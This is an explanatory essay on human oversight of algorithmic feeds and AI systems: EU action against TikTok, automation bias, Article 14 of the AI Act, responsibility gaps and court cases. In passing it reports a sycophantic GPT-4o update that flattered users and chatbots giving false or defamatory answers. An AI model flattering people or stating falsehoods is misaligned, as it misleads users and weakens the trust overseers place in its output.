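The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people say they want to see, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test its algorithm regularly. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, quotes a spokesperson who said TikTok would have to change its business model in Europe. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gave users "direct and intuitive control", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The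 Commission can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but it has no deadline for deciding. Világgazdaság notes that the Commission had by then accused TikTok of breaking the Act five times and had not fined it.

### Do clicks show what people want?

If people's clicks already express their wishes, the Commission is trying to fix a feed that gives users what they want. Economists call wishes inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and they have good reasons for trusting them over what people say they want. A man may say in a survey that he wants more documentaries because he likes to think of himself as someone who watches them, and then watch football every night. People also spend less time on a platform when researchers give them a chronological feed. A defender of TikTok could add that its users are free to switch off personalisation and almost never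 do.

Critics reply that people have considered wishes as well as impulses, and that a feed mostly measures the impulses. A guest who keeps eating crisps from a bowl may ask the host to take it away. She chose to do both, but the request is better evidence of how she wants the evening to go. People have little occasion to make such a request while scrolling. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that users who notice something wrong with their feed keep scrolling and rarely try to work out what it is.

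Their own trial offers a little evidence on this. In the group that had to do everything itself, videos people wanted to see made up 20.3 per cent of the feed and 21.0 per cent of viewing time. If people had watched wanted videos for much longer than unwanted ones, the second figure would have been well above the first. Viewing time was therefore almost no help in identifying which videos these few people wanted.

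Explicit choices have faults too. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), an experiment in which people rated news articles with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 44 of 146 participants failed a check for random clicking. A feed that relied only on buttons would also have very little information about the many people who never press them. Behaviour may be a better guide to some tastes than to others, since the ranking served the surveyed Twitter users worse on politics than on other subjects.

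Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. A platform could start half of its new users on a ranked feed and half on a chronological one, with the same visible and permanent switch between them. If people know what they want, the two groups should end up with similar shares on each feed. But if 90 per cent of each group stay where the company put them, 90 per cent of users will appear to prefer the ranked feed when it is the default, and only 10 per cent when it is not. Leaving a setting alone would then be weak evidence of what people want.

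A second experiment could let people choose each Sunday what their feed will show for the coming week, with no changes allowed until the next Sunday. Economists should accept the result, because a binding choice is behaviour and not just a stated preference. If people often excluded the videos they had been watching most, and excluded them again after a week without them, their clicks would be a poor guide to their considered wishes. If most people asked for their old feed back, the critics would have to explain why.

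The Dutch ruling allows a rougher test that needs no new software. In January 2026, Meta made the feed without profiling easier to find and keep in the Netherlands, but not in Belgium. If far more people now use it in the Netherlands and keep using it, the old design was stopping people from using a feed they wanted. If hardly anyone does, most people probably prefer the profiled feed or dislike what Meta removed from the alternative. Meta has the figures, but the Commission may not, since according to Fabbri it was still looking in August 2025 for a contractor to help it understand how often people use such controls.

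## Can a person in charge supervise the system, and who answers for it?

Few users change their settings, so control of a feed falls mostly to people whose job is to watch it. Human oversight means that a person watches a system and can correct, overrule or stop it. It appeals to people who want AI to stay a tool, because the supervisor is supposed to keep the system doing what people want and answer for it if it doesn't.

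### Two conditions for meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a campaign group. Many governments liked the principle, but it didn't tell engineers what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to make it more exact. They drew on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their own actions, and proposed two conditions that a system must meet:

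- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. This person can also see that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

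A system can produce good results without meeting the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow. Snow appeared behind most of the wolves, so the program would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition extends the reasoning people usually use to blame a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. With a complex machine, a designer or manager may have made the earlier choice instead of the person at the controls.

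The definition requires the system to track relevant human reasons but doesn't specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system could be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

### A feed and a content moderator

Facebook's 2018 ranking failed the tracking condition in much the same way as the wolf program, because it responded to comments when staff wanted meaningful conversations. But it also responded to the company's wish to slow the fall in engagement. People who disagree about whether that wish is a relevant moral reason will also disagree about whether the feed was under meaningful human control.

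Facebook's feed came closer to meeting the tracing condition over time. In early 2018 perhaps nobody at the company understood what the new weights would do. By 2020 some of its data scientists did, but they couldn't order the repair. The tracing condition would be more useful if it required the same person to have both the understanding and the authority to act on it.

People can't check every ranking a large feed produces. Suppose a platform produces 10 billion rankings a day and a person needs ten seconds to check one. She can check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the platform would need about 3.5 million checkers. If it checked a random sample of 10,000 a day instead, a fault that affects one ranking in a million would spoil 10,000 rankings every day, and the checkers would find one about every 100 days. People can supervise a feed's objective, its weights and its measured effects, but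 they have to leave almost all the individual decisions to the software.

A content moderator reviews individual posts flagged by software or users and decides whether they break the company's rules. She can respond to reasons that software may miss, for example that a video of a beating is evidence of a crime and not a threat. She therefore helps the system meet the tracking condition for the posts she sees.

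The moderator doesn't choose which posts reach her, write the rules or set the weights that made a post popular. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that someone in this position may influence one part of a process but not another part that matters more. She may also know little about how the ranking works, so the people who designed it and decided how many moderators to hire are often responsible when a hateful post spreads widely. Facebook's one Burmese-speaking moderator in 2014 was in the loop, but one person could not have supervised a country's posts, however skilled.

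### Why a supervisor may control very little

Wiener's worry about speed applies to supervisors too. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, describes some military systems that leave the final decision to a person but shorten the time from finding a target to attacking it to minutes or seconds. Office workers have a milder version of the problem when AI agents produce work faster than anyone can review it.

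Even with enough time, people tend to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead a supervisor to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. The column describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reports that London police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

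Automation bias is hard to see in ordinary performance figures. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts a day for removal and is right about 950 of them. A moderator who agrees with every flag will also be right 95 per cent of the time, which may satisfy her manager, but she will have caught none of the 50 mistakes she was employed to catch. If the software improves until it makes only one mistake a day, she will have even less reason to look closely at each post.

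Supervisors can also lose the skill they need. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite research finding that repeatedly relying on AI can make doctors who perform endoscopies worse at spotting problems without it. This is a problem for any plan in which machines do the routine work and people step in when something goes wrong, because people learn to recognise when something has gone wrong partly by doing the routine work.

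### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined step but keeps thinking about the problem.

They tested the idea on 1,372 people using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. A well-known puzzle of this kind concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, the results were:

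| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by about 12 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

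The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the harm, because many of these people would have given the same wrong answer without help. The drop in accuracy over all the puzzles, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, is a better measure. If the chatbot's wrong answers affected people only when they consulted it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on those puzzles, which is still a large effect given that people were free to ignore the chatbot.

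In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. So people can become better supervisors, although even the paid group accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

The participants weren't professional supervisors, and the researchers had made the chatbot far less reliable than it looked. Trusting a source that is usually right can be sensible. But most supervisors lack the help the paid group had. For example, a moderator who removes a post rarely finds out whether it would have hurt anyone.

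### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

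The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by another team that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at telling when to trust it. In the hotel experiment, people overruled the AI when it was right often enough to make the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own. If this pattern holds generally, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves, unless people also get better at judging when to intervene.

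Companies may still have reason to keep their supervisors after AI becomes more accurate than they are, because average accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious. Suppose a supervisor turns ten correct decisions a day into wrong ones, at a cost of €100 each, but once a year stops a mistake that would have cost €1 million. Her errors cost €365,000 a year, so she is well worth keeping. An experiment with a few dozen ordinary cases would record her errors but not the expensive mistake she prevents.

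Newer results are more encouraging. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, people who saw explanations of the AI's advice did 0.31 standard deviations worse with the AI than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone. When people got both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do 0.30 standard deviations better, though the true figure could be zero or slightly negative.

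Feedback lets people learn when to trust a machine, while an explanation alone may only make it sound more convincing. Berger and colleagues caution that none of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, also found that most of them reported benefits from combining people and AI. The benefits depended on training, how well the system fitted the task, and whether staff trusted it to the right degree. Most of these studies measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

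### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

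1. The rules assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that they can't do this reliably.
3. Officials nevertheless point to the human supervisor as a reason to adopt algorithms that they would otherwise consider too flawed to use.
4. When an algorithm does harm, its makers and the agency's leaders can blame the supervisor.
5. So the rules protect flawed algorithms, and the people who chose them, better than they protect the public.

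A Wisconsin case illustrates the third step. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has the influence that worried the court.

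Human supervisors can add mistakes of their own as well as miss the system's. Green cites studies from several parts of the United States in which judges often overruled a program's advice to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Green would have agencies improve an algorithm that people don't trust, or stop using it. He wants them to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that any planned oversight works, and then to submit their case to public review. This would move supervision from the clerk who sees one case at a time to the people who decide whether to use the system.

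### What a good supervisor needs

Defenders of oversight can accept most of Green's evidence and reply that it describes badly designed jobs. Green himself mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening program's errors. Airlines have also learned from accidents to train pilots in how each automatic mode can fail, and to encourage them to fly by hand sometimes to keep their skills.

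Employers can also test the people who supervise a system. Airports insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine, which keeps the staff alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A platform could likewise put known mistakes into its moderators' queues. If moderators caught only 10 of 50 planted mistakes, the company would learn that its oversight was weak before an outsider did.

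A supervisor who notices a problem must also have the power to act. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o resisted automation bias, but managers overruled them. Oversight worked much better once the people who saw the problem and the people who could stop the system agreed.

This reply is persuasive for a hospital or a cockpit, where trained people handle a limited number of cases and often learn how they turned out. People supervising a feed have far too many cases and get very little feedback. Green's proposal suits a feed better, because a few people with authority can decide whether to release a ranking formula, even though no number of moderators could check what it does each day.

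### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

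- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

When a system identifies someone remotely from features such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. However, the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

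The list covers most of what a supervisor needs, and another article requires organisations that use these systems to give their supervisors training and authority. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine. Article 14 would be stronger if it required companies to measure how many mistakes their supervisors catch.

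No company has to comply with the Act's rules for high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a change to the law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not ordinary social media feeds or general-purpose chatbots. The main European rules for large feeds are in the Digital Services Act.

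### The responsibility gap

If supervisors often can't control a system, it may be unfair to blame them for what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with machines that learn, it may be unfair to blame anyone. In outline:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns from experience comes to follow rules that its maker didn't write and can't fully predict.
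3. The person who operates it can't predict them either.
4. So such a machine can do harm for which nobody is fairly to blame.

The term "responsibility gap" comes from this argument. Matthias thought society would have to accept the gap or stop using such machines, and he didn't consider stopping realistic.

People who think, as Bryson does, that makers and owners always answer for their machines reject the first premise. A company that can't predict its product still chose to release it, and can be blamed for that choice, just as the drunk driver can be blamed for drinking. This argument works well when the company could have foreseen the kind of harm, if not the particular case. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so the company could hardly claim that the flattery was unforeseeable.

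It works less well for harm that nobody had reason to expect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge or intention. A legislature can therefore make companies pay for all the damage their systems do, but it can't make an executive guilty of something she could not have known. Matthias's gap remains for some kinds of blame, but victims can still be compensated.

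### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In a complex automated system, she writes, a human may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. She calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest person.

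After the fatal crash of 2018, prosecutors did not charge Uber, which was testing the car. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, staying alert for hours while a machine does nearly all the driving.

In another case, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief both blamed the officers. Green points out that the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the software.

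Chatbot users can end up in a similar position. A company can warn that its chatbot makes mistakes and that users should check important information. If a user then acts on bad advice, the company can say he failed to check. The warning is reasonable in itself, but Shaw and Nave's results suggest that many people won't check, and a company that knows this can't rely on users to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

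### Whose act is a feed's output?

American courts have to decide whose act it is when software selects a post or writes a sentence. The answer matters for feeds because the First Amendment protects speakers from government interference, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from many lawsuits over what other people post. A company therefore has a reason to call its feed its own speech when a state tries to regulate it, and other people's speech when a victim sues.

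*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. But a majority said that a platform that selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper editor does. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

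Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wrote separately about that gap. She reasoned that if people design an algorithm to hide posts that support a certain candidate, the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out which posts those are.

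Most feeds fall between Barrett's examples. The weights that employees set look like a human choice, but the position of a particular post on someone's screen looks much less like one. Her question is therefore hard to answer for a whole feed, and a court might have to ask it about each part separately.

Eight weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court applied the reasoning of *Moody* against a platform. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, died after trying a "blackout challenge" shown in a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that if a platform's selection of posts is its own expression, the recommendation was TikTok's own act, and Section 230 did not protect it. The judges suggested that the result might have been different if Anderson had found the video through a search.

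Other courts have disagreed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court threw out a claim that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It treated ranking posts as an ordinary part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects. Later that year a New York appeals court dismissed similar claims about a mass shooting in Buffalo. It reasoned that the platforms were protected either way, by Section 230 if the content was other people's and by the First Amendment if the feed was their own speech. On that view, people harmed by a company's decision about what to show its users cannot sue over it.

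Plaintiffs have had more success suing over a platform's design than over its posts. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The same week, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety. The companies said they would appeal, and the verdicts don't bind other courts. But both juries could hold the companies responsible for how their people had chosen to build and describe the products, without deciding who had chosen a particular post.

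With chatbots, companies can't so easily say that somebody else wrote the words. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a man who had relied on wrong information about fares from its chatbot. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was an agent responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as the airline's tool, because it was part of the airline's website.

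In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the makers of a companion chatbot after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge was not prepared to accept, at that early stage, that the output was speech, and she let the mother proceed with claims that the app was a defective product. The parties settled in early 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question. Her decision suggests that when a company gives its software more freedom, so that a chatbot's words express less human choice, the company has a weaker claim to be a speaker and the chatbot looks more like a product whose maker must answer for its defects.

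The same month, OpenAI won a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT's answer to a journalist had included the false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI partly because the journalist had received a warning from ChatGPT that it could be wrong and had soon established that the story was false. The ruling is easy to defend because the journalist checked the story. A court would have a harder case if the reader had believed the chatbot, as most of Shaw and Nave's participants did.
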